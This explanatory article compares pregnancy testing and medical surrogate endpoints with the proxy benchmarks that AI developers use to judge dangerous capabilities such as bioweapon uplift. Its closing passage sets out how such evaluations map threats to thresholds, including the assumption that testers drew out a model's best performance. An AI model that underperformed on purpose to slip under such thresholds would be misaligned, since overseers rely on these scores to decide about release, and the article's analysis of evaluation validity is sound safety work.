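# Surrogate markers in AI safety evaluations: what a pregnancy test shows about testing for dangerous capabilities

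## What does a pregnancy test measure, and how can it be wrong?

A home pregnancy test measures the hormone human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG) in urine. This hormone nearly always comes from the tissue that will form the placenta, so a positive result is usually right. But some women have hCG without being pregnant, and some pregnant women have too little for the test to detect. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on indirect evidence. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, they give it questions and practice tasks and treat the scores as signs of that ability, because they can't run a real attempt.

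The *target condition* is what a tester wants to know about, such as a pregnancy or a dangerous capability. A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that would materially help someone, or the system itself, to cause severe harm. A *marker* is a measurable quantity that people read as a sign of the target condition. The marker for pregnancy is hCG, and the marker for AI is often the score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A *non-indicator* is anything that changes the marker's reading without a matching change in the target condition. A *time lag* is a delay between a change in the target condition and the resulting change in the marker, or between a measurement and its use. In AI testing, *elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, computing time or further training.

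### From implantation to a line on a strip

A pregnancy test cannot detect fertilisation alone. The fertilised egg takes five or six days to become a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells, and begins to implant in the lining of the womb around day seven. As it implants, its outer cells, the trophoblast, start to release hCG, which *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* treats as the earliest dependable sign that an embryo exists. Estimates of the timing vary slightly. *β-Human Chorionic Gonadotropin Dynamics in Early Gestational Events* (Larraín and Caradeux, 2024) puts implantation five to seven days after fertilisation, while *Evidence-based pregnancy testing in clinical trials* (Morse, Calvert and colleagues, 2018) allows at least eight to ten.

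The hormone keeps the ovary producing progesterone, which the early pregnancy needs. Its concentration, measured in international units per litre (IU/L), initially doubles every 1.4 to 2.1 days by Larraín and Caradeux's figures. *New discoveries on the biology and detection of human chorionic gonadotropin* (Cole, 2009) compiles median blood values of hCG, which rise from 22 IU/L three weeks after the last menstrual period to 239 at four weeks, 3,683 at five and 128,300 at nine. The median then falls to about 21,000 in the later months.

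hCG has two chains, alpha and beta. The alpha chain also occurs in three other hormones, including luteinising hormone (LH), which triggers ovulation. Cole recounts that the first radioimmunoassay for hCG, developed in 1967, also detected LH, which limited its use in early pregnancy. Assays that targeted the beta chain followed in 1973 and largely solved the problem.

Modern strips use a sandwich immunoassay, in which two antibodies (proteins that bind to a particular molecular shape) hold the hormone hCG between them. *A Case of a Negative Urine Pregnancy Test in a Multiple Gestation* (Reitz, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. Urine soaks into one end of the strip and picks up antibodies that carry tiny gold particles. If the urine contains hCG, these antibodies bind to it, and the liquid carries them to a line of fixed antibodies, which bind to the same hCG molecules at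 another site. The gold collects there and forms a coloured line. Gold-carrying antibodies that have not bound hCG flow on and colour a control line, which shows that the strip ran. The result is positive if both lines appear and negative if only the control line does.

The amount of hormone needed for a positive result depends on the test. Morse and colleagues list typical thresholds of 20 to 25 IU/L for urine tests and about 10 IU/L for yes-or-no blood tests. Blood tests that measure the amount of hormone can detect about 2 IU/L, but laboratories usually count only results above 5 IU/L as positive. "Threshold" can mean the level at which half of all samples test positive or the level at which all of them do.

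Cole describes 15 variants of hCG in blood and urine. A form with enlarged sugar side chains makes up 89% of the hCG in blood at implantation, but about 4% by the tenth week. Test kits use different antibodies, which bind different variants, so two tests can give different results for the same sample.

### Positive results without a pregnancy

A patient's own antibodies can produce a positive reading when no hCG is present. Many assays use mouse antibodies, and some people carry antibodies against mouse proteins because of contact with mice or exposure to certain drugs and imaging agents. These anti-mouse antibodies can bind both of the assay's antibodies at once, linking them as hCG would. Racek, Potočová and colleagues (2023), in *False positive result of human chorionic gonadotropin caused by human anti-mouse antibodies*, describe a 45-year-old woman whose period was late. Her blood showed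 about 1,450 IU/L of hCG, but ultrasound found no pregnancy in the womb. Doctors suspected an ectopic pregnancy, one that has implanted outside the womb and can rupture. They explored her uterus twice, performed a laparoscopy, and were considering methotrexate, a drug that ends such pregnancies, when a university hospital tested her blood with a different manufacturer's assay. That assay measured less than 1 IU/L of hCG, while the original type measured 2,265 IU/L in the same blood.

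She was not pregnant and had practically no hCG. Nine years earlier, doctors had examined her coronary arteries because of a raised reading for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and found nothing wrong. That test was also a sandwich assay using mouse antibodies. Racek and colleagues think the same interference may have caused that reading too, though nobody tested for it at the time.

This kind of interference is rare, and it usually doesn't affect home tests because the antibodies are too large to pass into urine. In *A phantom human chorionic gonadotropin in the case of molar pregnancy*, Usui, Sato and colleagues (2024) found one case among roughly 1,200 patients their hospital had followed over 20 years. But that patient's urine later gave weak positive readings on the same assay, perhaps because a little of the antibody had leaked through.

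A test can also measure hCG correctly in a woman who isn't pregnant, because the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, can release small amounts of the hormone, especially around and after menopause. *Management of Nonpregnant Women with Elevated Human Chorionic Gonadotropin* (Schmid, Reilly and Oehler, 2013) describes a 51-year-old woman with cramps, spotting and blood hCG levels between 16.2 and 32.8 IU/L. Her doctors found no sign of a pregnancy in scans or in tissue scraped from the lining of her uterus. They checked for interfering antibodies, found none, and confirmed that the hormone was real. They then concluded that she had a hidden ectopic pregnancy and gave her methotrexate, which made no difference. Hormone replacement therapy, which suppresses the pituitary, brought her hCG below 2 IU/L within two weeks. A more accurate hCG test would not have prevented this mistake, because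 the doctors drew the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement.

Morse and colleagues simulated pregnancy testing in drug trials and found that pituitary hCG caused false positives only in blood tests with thresholds between 5 and 19 IU/L. They conclude that the problem is essentially confined to blood tests. That is probably true as a rule, but Schmid and colleagues' patient also had a positive urine test.

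The hormone also has other sources. Fertility clinics inject it, some bodybuilders take it, and some supplements contain it. A hydatidiform mole, an abnormal growth of placental tissue, produces large amounts of it. So do choriocarcinoma, a cancer of the same tissue, and some tumours of the ovary. Schmid and colleagues also list cancers of the bladder, kidney, prostate, gut, breast and lung. An unexpected positive can delay a cancer patient's chemotherapy, according to CAP Today's *In cancer patients, 90 percent of false-positives eliminated*.

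Very early pregnancy loss causes more false positives than all these other causes combined. An embryo implants, produces hCG for a few days and dies at about the time the next period is due. Morse and colleagues estimate that this happens in 15% to 20% of conceptions. They call the results "biological" false positives, as opposed to the "classic" ones caused by antibodies, the pituitary or outside sources of the hormone. Whether they are false positives at all depends on the target condition. The result is correct if the test is meant to detect implantation, but wrong if it is meant to predict whether the woman will have a baby. A test that responds to hCG could not have avoided that error, because the hormone was present.

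False positives do the most damage when doctors treat patients on the hCG result alone. In trophoblastic tumours, the group that includes choriocarcinoma, chemotherapy is standard once hCG is detectable, even if scans show no growth. Usui and colleagues cite a ten-year series from a reference service in the United States in which 62 of 83 patients with false-positive results had received needless chemotherapy or a hysterectomy because their doctors presumed they had such a disease. That proportion probably overstates the danger of a typical false positive, since a reference service tends to see cases that have already gone badly or puzzled someone. Usui and colleagues' own patient, a woman of 23 who had had a hydatidiform mole removed, came close to the same treatment. One assay showed hCG at 11 to 14 IU/L for months, but a second assay detected none. Her doctors did not treat her, and she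 later had two healthy children.

### Negative results during a pregnancy

Most false negatives come from testing too soon. Before implantation there is no hCG to detect, so a more sensitive strip would not help. A missed period does not guarantee that the hormone is present, because the woman may have ovulated late or the embryo may have implanted late. Priyadarshini, Manas and Prabhu (2022), in *False Negative Urine Pregnancy Test*, put the best sensitivity achievable on the first day of a missed period at 90%, which means that any test taken that day would miss at least one pregnancy in ten.

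Many people test earlier still. Boston University's *Testing Early for Pregnancy May Produce False Negative Results* (2026) reports on 6,569 women who were trying to conceive and recorded more than 20,000 home tests between 2018 and 2024. Nearly 41% first tested at least four days before their period was due. Early testers who were pregnant were more than five times as likely as those who waited until their period was due to get a negative result followed by a positive one. They were also more than three times as likely to get a positive followed by a negative, which probably reflects an early miscarriage. Part of both differences is unavoidable, because women who wait skip the days when a false negative is most likely and may never learn of a pregnancy that lasted less than a week.

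The chance of detection changes quickly over those days. Alexandra Sundermann, an epidemiologist who worked on the study, has since helped build an online calculator from similar data. In Contemporary OB/GYN's *Positively Pregnant tool helps patients time home pregnancy testing* (2026), she gives the example of a woman whose chance of testing positive, if she is pregnant, rises from 52% to 88% in two days.

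A test can also fail because there is too much hormone, so a faint or missing line can mean either very little hCG or an enormous amount. Over most of the range, more hCG makes the line stronger, but at extreme concentrations it makes the line fade. There is then so much hCG that the gold-carrying antibodies and the fixed antibodies on the test line each bind separate molecules. No molecule joins the two, so the gold flows past. This is called the hook effect, after the shape of the graph of signal against concentration, which rises and then falls.

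Reitz and colleagues reported a false negative in a 34-year-old woman who had tested positive at about eight weeks. Several weeks later, she went to a second emergency department with severe nausea, and a urine test there was negative. She had kept the paperwork from her first visit. An ultrasound showed at least two embryos, and her blood contained 347,737 IU/L of hCG. She later gave birth to triplets.

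That number can't be taken as the level at which the hook effect begins. It was measured in blood, while the failed test used urine, and the level that triggers the effect differs between assays. Reitz and colleagues give a range of 5,000 to 20,000 IU/L but don't name an assay. That range can't hold for every kit on the market, because the median blood level at nine weeks of pregnancy is 128,300 IU/L in Cole's figures, and women do not routinely test negative then.

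A fragment of the hormone can have a similar effect. As pregnancy advances, the kidneys break down more of the hCG they excrete into a piece called the beta core fragment. In some kits, this fragment attaches to only one of the two antibodies, so it uses up binding sites without completing a sandwich. Researchers have confirmed this by adding purified fragment to a pregnant woman's urine, which turned the test negative.

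The fragment may explain a case that Priyadarshini and colleagues attribute to the ordinary hook effect. A 33-year-old woman with a spinal infection had a negative urine test and then a CT scan of her abdomen, which exposes a fetus to radiation. The scan showed that she was 18 weeks pregnant. By that stage total hCG has fallen well below its peak and the fragment is the main form in urine, so the fragment seems at least as good an explanation. Priyadarshini and colleagues do not report retesting diluted urine, which would have shown whether an excess of any substance caused the negative result.

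*Unrecognised Second-Trimester Pregnancy With Fetal Demise Presenting as Acute Abdomen* (Desouky, 2025) reports another negative test at 18 weeks, with a much simpler cause. The fetus had died, the placenta was failing, and hCG had dropped. The woman still needed urgent care for a pregnancy she did not know about.

### The hormone arrives late and leaves late

Even a perfectly accurate measurement of hCG would detect pregnancy late. Lenton, Neal and Sulaiman (1982), in *Plasma concentrations of human chorionic gonadotropin from the time of implantation*, measured the hormone daily in 19 women with normal pregnancies, counting days from the LH surge that triggers ovulation. It had risen in one woman by day 8, in three by day 9, and in all 19 by day 11. Depending on the definition of pregnancy, the delay is more than a week from fertilisation or a day or two from implantation.

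The delay at the end of a pregnancy is longer. Larraín and Caradeux report that among 710 women with miscarriages whose levels were already falling, hCG took 12 to 16 days on average to become negligible, depending on the starting level. Levels are often far higher at the time of an induced abortion, and the hormone then lasts longer. Steier, Bergsjø and Myking (1984) followed 36 women after first-trimester abortions and could detect hCG for 16 to 60 days, with a median of 30. *Plasma human chorionic gonadotropin levels after induced abortion*, a study of 44 patients with an average starting level of 48,342 IU/L, also reports a figure of 30 days. Home tests are less sensitive than these blood assays and turn negative sooner. Veldhuis (2026) estimates in *Can I take a pregnancy test to confirm that the abortion was successful?*, a patient advice page, that one person in two still tests positive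 three weeks after a successful abortion with pills, and one in five after four weeks.

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this. If a substance halves at a steady rate, the time it takes to fall below a test's threshold is

time = half-life × log₂(starting level ÷ threshold).

The review article *hCG* gives successive half-lives of 3.6, 18 and 53 hours for the hormone after a full-term birth. If we use the slowest throughout and treat blood and urine alike, a level of 50,000 IU/L takes about 11 halvings, or 24 days, to fall below a threshold of 25, and fewer than six, or about 12 days, to fall below 1,000. The real decline is faster at first, and leftover placental tissue can prolong it, but the estimate is close to the observed times. Because the hormone takes so long to clear, some clinics deliberately use an insensitive test after an abortion. The trial protocol *Simplified follow-up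 after medical abortion using a low-sensitivity urinary pregnancy test* has women in Rajasthan test themselves after 10 to 14 days with a threshold of 1,000 IU/L. A sensitive strip would give too many false positives at that point, and waiting four weeks could take a continuing pregnancy past the stage at which abortion is readily available there.

If hCG doubles every 1.4 to 2.1 days, a test with a threshold of 5 IU/L detects a pregnancy three to five days earlier than one with a threshold of 25 IU/L. But the lower threshold also keeps the test positive for longer after a pregnancy has ended, and it allows hCG from the pituitary to cause a positive result.

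Larraín and Caradeux warn that an ectopic pregnancy can rupture even while hCG is falling or already very low, and they advise doctors to keep monitoring women at risk until hCG reaches the non-pregnant range.

### What a single result is worth

Two numbers describe how often a test is right. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it detects, here the share of pregnant women who test positive. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. (Manufacturers also use "sensitivity" for the smallest amount of hormone a kit can register, which is a property of the chemistry and not of the diagnosis.) Someone holding a positive strip wants to know something else: how likely she is to be pregnant given the result. That is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends on how common pregnancy is among the people who take the test:

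positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and give it to 10,000 women in each of two groups.

| | 20% are pregnant | 1% are pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnant, test positive | 1,800 | 90 |
| Pregnant, test negative | 200 | 10 |
| Not pregnant, test positive | 80 | 99 |
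| Not pregnant, test negative | 7,920 | 9,801 |
| Chance of pregnancy after a positive result | 96% | 48% |
| Chance of pregnancy after a negative result | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The test is the same in both columns. In the group where pregnancy is rare, the false positives come from 9,900 women and the true positives from only 100, so a positive result is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For a positive result, it is 90 in both groups (0.90 ÷ 0.01). Multiplying the odds of pregnancy before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Odds of 1 to 4 become 90 to 4, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 90 to 99.

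A test's positive predictive value depends on the proportion of tested women who are pregnant. Reitz and colleagues quote a sensitivity of up to 100% for urine tests in clinical use, a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 98.3%. These figures are consistent only if about a third of the women tested were pregnant. In a group where 1% are pregnant, the same test would have a positive predictive value of about 56%. A kit's sensitivity also depends on the day it is used, as Sundermann's example of 52% and 88% shows.

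People who run drug trials test for pregnancy to keep experimental drugs away from embryos, so they care most about the negative result. Morse and colleagues surveyed 39 people involved in designing and reviewing such trials, who rated the *negative predictive value*, the chance that a woman with a negative test is not pregnant, above cost and convenience. In each of five scenarios, roughly half or more of them wanted the risk of a missed pregnancy to be at most 1 in 10,000, and some wanted 1 in 100,000. In a group where only 1% are pregnant, the test in the table misses about one pregnancy for every 1,000 negative results.

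## When is one measurement a valid stand-in for another?

A woman takes a home pregnancy test to find out whether she is pregnant now. A researcher comparing two fertility treatments could use the same test to predict which treatment will lead to more births, months before the first baby is born. Even if the test detects pregnancy accurately, the researcher's prediction may be wrong.

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), distinguishes diagnostic biomarkers from surrogate endpoints. Doctors use a *diagnostic biomarker* to detect or confirm a disease or condition. Researchers use a *surrogate endpoint* in a clinical trial instead of measuring directly how a patient "feels, functions, or survives", because they expect it to predict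 a benefit to the patient.

The two uses need different evidence. Researchers check a diagnostic marker by comparing test results with a reference diagnosis and calculating the sensitivity and specificity. Checking a surrogate endpoint usually takes randomised trials that measure both the marker and the outcome, because researchers need to know what happens to the outcome when a treatment changes the marker. Some measurements are used both ways. Doctors diagnose hypertension from repeated blood pressure readings, and regulators accept a fall in blood pressure as evidence that a drug prevents strokes.

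AI developers also use benchmark scores in both ways. When they test a new model to see whether it could help someone make a weapon, they use the score as a diagnostic marker. If they then try to train weapons knowledge out of the model and cite its lower score as proof of success, they use the score as a surrogate endpoint. Even if scores had closely matched ability in every earlier model, the lower score would not show that this training removed the ability.

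A test can predict outcomes well for individual patients and still mislead about which treatment is better, as an invented fertility trial shows. Suppose 1,000 women receive a standard treatment and 1,000 receive a new one. On the standard treatment, 400 women test positive and 320 of them give birth. On the new treatment, 500 test positive and 300 give birth. Nobody who tests negative has a baby, so in both groups a positive test is a very good sign. But a trial that counted positive tests would favour the new treatment, even though it leads to fewer births. This could happen if the new treatment helped weak embryos to implant but many of them then died within days.

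### Prentice's criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for a true outcome only if a test of whether the treatments differ on the measurement is also a valid test of whether they differ on the outcome. Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so he also gave a condition that researchers can examine in a single dataset. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. In the notation of Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, the condition is

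f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S),

where f(T | S) means the probability distribution of T among patients with a given value of S. In words, the outcome is independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known. Two patients with the same reading must have the same prospects, whichever treatment produced that reading. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so f(T | S) must differ from f(T).

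The condition works because the outcomes under any treatment depend on how often each reading occurs and on what happens to patients with that reading:

f(T | Z) = Σ f(T | S = s, Z) × f(S = s | Z), summed over all readings s.

If Prentice's condition holds, the first factor is the same for every treatment, so a treatment that doesn't change the readings can't change the outcome. In the fertility example the first factor differs between treatments, since 80% of positive tests lead to a birth on the standard treatment but only 60% on the new one. Inferring a change in the outcome from a change in the surrogate requires a further assumption, because a treatment might improve some patients' readings and worsen others' so that the effects on average risk cancel exactly. Prentice considered this unlikely in most trials but thought researchers should justify ruling it out.

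Under this definition, a marker is a valid surrogate only for comparing particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol, which can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure.

He also worked through a case in which the condition is hard to meet. Trials of breast cancer screening take many years if they count deaths, so researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. For that to work, screening must not change the risk of death among women without an advanced diagnosis, or among women with one. The first requirement calls for a broad definition of "advanced" that leaves out only cancers with very little risk. The second calls for a narrow definition, because a broad one would include both small tumours found by screening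 and larger ones found later. A definition that meets one requirement may therefore fail the other.

Proving that the condition holds is harder still. The usual approach is to adjust for the surrogate statistically and see whether any effect of the treatment remains, but a small trial may miss an effect that does remain. Other statisticians proposed calculating the proportion of the treatment's effect that disappears after the adjustment, which should be close to 100% for a good surrogate. When Buyse and colleagues did this with data from two ovarian cancer trials, they got 134%. The result exceeded 100% because the adjustment had reversed the direction of the estimated effect, so it was not a true proportion.

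Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, where the intervention improved blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol, yet deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected. One reason, he suggested, is that the benefit of reducing a risk factor may take a long time to appear and may never make up for earlier years of exposure.

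### Why correlation is not enough

A marker can correlate closely with an outcome for several reasons, and only some of them make it a good surrogate. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, drew these possibilities as causal diagrams. In the most favourable one, the disease affects the marker, the marker affects the outcome, and the treatment affects the outcome only through that chain. Four others show arrangements in which a surrogate fails.

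A marker can be a poor stand-in for an outcome when the disease causes both but the marker doesn't affect the outcome. A treatment can then improve the marker without improving the outcome, as when paracetamol lowers a fever without killing the bacteria causing it.

In another case, the disease does harm by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the marker. The patient benefits, but less than a doctor would expect from the improved reading. Untreated patients with bad readings tend to have damage from the other routes too, so estimates based on their records overstate the benefit of improving the reading.

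A treatment may also help patients in a way that doesn't affect the marker. A trial that relied on the marker would underestimate the treatment's benefit or miss it. Buyse and colleagues mention an example from AIDS research, where changes in the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, accounted for only part of the treatment's effect on patients' health.

Finally, a treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process the marker reflects. Hormone replacement therapy after the menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, so doctors long assumed that the therapy would protect the heart. In a randomised trial, however, women who took the hormones had more cardiac events than those who took a placebo.

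Records from untreated patients can look the same in all these cases, because the cases differ in what the treatment does. More such records would help estimate the correlation more precisely but would not show which case is true.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give an example in which the correlation is almost perfect and the surrogate is still useless. Half the patients, chosen at random, receive a treatment A (A = 1 if treated, 0 if not). Half are in good health beforehand (X = 1) and half are not (X = 0). The surrogate S and the outcome Y, for which higher values are better, are

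S = A + αX + noise, and Y = −A + αX + noise,

where α is the influence of prior health and each noise term is an independent random quantity with a variance of 1. The correlation between S and Y is (α² − 1) ÷ (α² + 5). If α is 10, that is 99 ÷ 105, or about 0.94. Yet the treatment raises the surrogate by one point and lowers the outcome by one point in every patient. Prior health affects both measurements so strongly that it hides the treatment's opposite effects. A doctor who gave the treatment to everyone whose surrogate it improved would harm all of them.

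### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, and the FDA approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, because they did this. Nobody had tested whether suppressing the extra beats also reduced sudden deaths, though it was reasonable to expect that it would.

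The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was designed to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths. It enrolled survivors of heart attacks who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Before randomising anyone, the researchers gave each patient up to three drugs in turn to find one that suppressed the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), this succeeded in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, or 75%. The researchers randomised only those patients to the drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already responded to treatment in everyone they compared.

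After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was about 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo in the final analysis.

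| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

That is nearly five extra deaths for every 100 people treated. Most were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so these less serious events gave little warning of the extra deaths.

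The researchers did not know how the drugs had killed people. Extra beats may be only a sign of damaged heart muscle, in which case suppressing them would have done no good. Or they may contribute to sudden death, and the drugs may have done enough other harm to outweigh the benefit of suppressing them. The death counts fit either explanation, but they show that the drugs had some harmful effect that the number of extra beats did not reflect.

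The result applies to the kind of patient the trial enrolled, and the preliminary report states that nobody knew whether it would hold for others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied it too broadly by avoiding flecainide in patients with quite different heart conditions, for which there is no direct evidence of harm. A surrogate's failure, like its success, can be limited to particular patients and treatments.

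### Validity among patients and across trials

Buyse and colleagues assess a surrogate's validity at two levels. At the *individual level*, they ask whether patients with better readings have better outcomes. At the *trial level*, they ask whether treatments that improve the reading more also improve the outcome more. A surrogate can do well at the individual level and still fail at the trial level.

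Suppose researchers test four drugs on 1,000 patients each and compare each group with a control group of the same size. Each patient's marker reading is either good or bad. All the figures are invented.

| | Patients with a good reading | Deaths among them | Deaths among patients with a bad reading | All deaths | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 500 | 50 (10%) | 250 (50%) | 300 | – |
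| Drug A | 800 | 80 (10%) | 100 (50%) | 180 | −120 |
| Drug B | 800 | 208 (26%) | 132 (66%) | 340 | +40 |
| Drug C | 600 | 12 (2%) | 168 (42%) | 180 | −120 |
| Drug D | 600 | 108 (18%) | 232 (58%) | 340 | +40 |

In all five groups, patients with a bad reading are 40 percentage points more likely to die than patients with a good one. A doctor could use the marker to identify the patients most at risk, but not to choose a drug. Drugs A and B each give 300 more patients a good reading, yet A prevents 120 deaths and B causes 40. Drugs C and D each give only 100 more patients a good reading, yet C also prevents 120 deaths and D also causes 40.

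Only drug A meets Prentice's condition, because patients on it die at the same rate as control patients with the same reading. Drugs B and D have a side effect that kills patients regardless of their reading, and drug C saves lives in a way the marker does not measure.

Buyse and colleagues measure each kind of validity on a scale from 0 to 1. The individual-level figure is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients, after adjusting for trial and treatment. The trial-level figure, in its simplest form, is the squared correlation across trials between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. This trial-level figure is zero for the four invented drugs. When it is close to 1, researchers can use the effect on the surrogate in a new trial to predict the effect on the outcome, with a margin of error.

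A single trial, however large, provides only one pair of effects. A line through one point can have any slope unless the researchers assume that it also passes through the origin, meaning that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. The arrhythmia drugs show that this assumption is risky.

Buyse and colleagues applied their method to four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients in total. The surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed, and the outcome was survival time. Four trials were too few for the analysis, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate small trial, which gave 50 units. The figures were about 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level, and they concluded that time to progression was a good surrogate. Using it would not have saved much time, though, because most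 patients died within a year of progression.

All four trials behind that result compared the same two drug combinations, which differed by one drug. The agreement among 50 groups of patients is good evidence about those treatments, but it is weak evidence about a new drug that works differently.

Their other example was a trial of interferon for age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys vision. The surrogate was the change in a patient's eyesight after six months, and the outcome was the change after a year. Both measured eyesight, only six months apart, but the figures were just 0.69 across treatment centres and 0.48 among patients. Buyse and colleagues judged both too low for the six-month result to replace the one-year result.

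### What surrogates have achieved in drug approval

The main argument for surrogates is that measuring the outcome itself can be very slow. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* that trials measuring how patients feel, function or survive need substantial resources. Using surrogates can mean fewer patients, shorter follow-up and lower costs. If a disease takes ten years to kill, waiting for deaths in a trial will keep a good drug from patients who could have used it.

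*Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that wants faster clinical trials, adds that slow trials discourage companies from looking for treatments at all. It cites a 2015 study which found that the FDA relied on short-term surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only 53% in solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study attributed the extra investment to shorter trials. The two kinds of cancer differ in other ways, so trial length may not explain all of it, but companies have an obvious reason to prefer research that pays off while their patents last.

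Some surrogates are well supported, such as blood pressure for stroke. In December 2025 the FDA qualified bone mineral density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials, after an effort that began in 2013 and drew on decades of trial data. Even a well-supported surrogate does not capture every harm. For example, bisphosphonates, which increase bone density, also raise the risk of an unusual type of fracture.

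A surrogate can also work for one disease and fail for another. *Progression-free survival* is the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse. According to the Institute for Progress, it predicts overall survival very well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer based on progression-free survival, then withdrew that approval when later trials found that patients did not live longer.

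The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes *validated* surrogates from *reasonably likely* ones. A surrogate is validated when clinical data provide strong evidence that effects on it predict a specific benefit, and reasonably likely when it has a strong scientific rationale but not enough clinical data. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases based on their effect on a reasonably likely surrogate. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit.

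Surrogates have a mixed record in drug approval. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) point out that many drugs with accelerated approval never reach full approval after trials with clinical endpoints. Full approval does not prove that a drug helps people live longer either, because the FDA can grant it on a surrogate that it considers validated. The Institute for Progress reports that cancer drugs approved on surrogates typically stay on the market even when later trials fail to show that they improve survival.

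The approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how weak the evidence for a "reasonably likely" surrogate can be. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it reduced amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, although several large trials had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow patients' decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage of the drug, which cost $56,000 a year and later left the market.

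Many surrogates in current use have never been properly checked against patient outcomes across trials. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 systematic review of 37 surrogate markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) that compared treatments' effects on the marker with their effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations. The 22 unstudied markers may be valid surrogates, but regulators have relied on them without knowing whether they are.

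Researchers have begun to use the predictions of AI models as surrogates, and these have the same problem. Dean and colleagues consider a model that learns from untreated patients to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors could run the model before and after a treatment and count any fall in predicted risk as the treatment's benefit. But even a model that is extremely accurate in untreated patients might be wrong about the treatment, if the treatment changes the risk of heart failure in a way that doesn't show up in the recording. Testing the model on untreated patients wouldn't reveal this error. When researchers can't be sure that the recording captures the treatment's whole effect, Dean and colleagues recommend measuring the real outcome in a small number of treated patients and using the results to correct the model's estimate.

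## What do AI developers measure in place of dangerous capabilities?

Drug researchers who distrust a surrogate endpoint can measure the real outcome in a small number of patients, but AI developers can't do this for the capabilities that worry them most. To find out directly whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a developer would have to give the model to some amateurs and see whether they succeeded. That would be a crime in most countries, and a success could start an epidemic. It would also take too long, probably much longer than the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was less than eleven weeks.

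Developers therefore rely on *proxy tests*, which stand in for a dangerous capability that nobody measures directly. Making such a test safer tends to move it further from the target condition. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's test results and safeguards, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through the receptors of various mammals. The academics who supplied the data had used modified viruses that couldn't reproduce and had introduced no new mutations. OpenAI acknowledges that the task is less relevant to a real threat than the design problem it stands in for.

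### From a threat to a decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the procedure that leading developers follow. A developer works out how a model could cause harm, designs proxy tasks, tries to get the model to do them, and acts if the model succeeds, for example by withholding it. The table applies this procedure to one biological threat and adds the intermediate steps.

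| Step | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with basic training uses a model to make a known virus | The developer has thought of every serious threat |
| What an attacker needs | Working out why an experiment failed | The attacker can't get round this step |
| Proxy test | Questions about failed virology experiments | A model that can't answer them can't give the dangerous help |
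| Score | Share of questions answered correctly | The testers got the model's best performance |
| Threshold | The average score of expert virologists | A model that scores lower is not dangerous |
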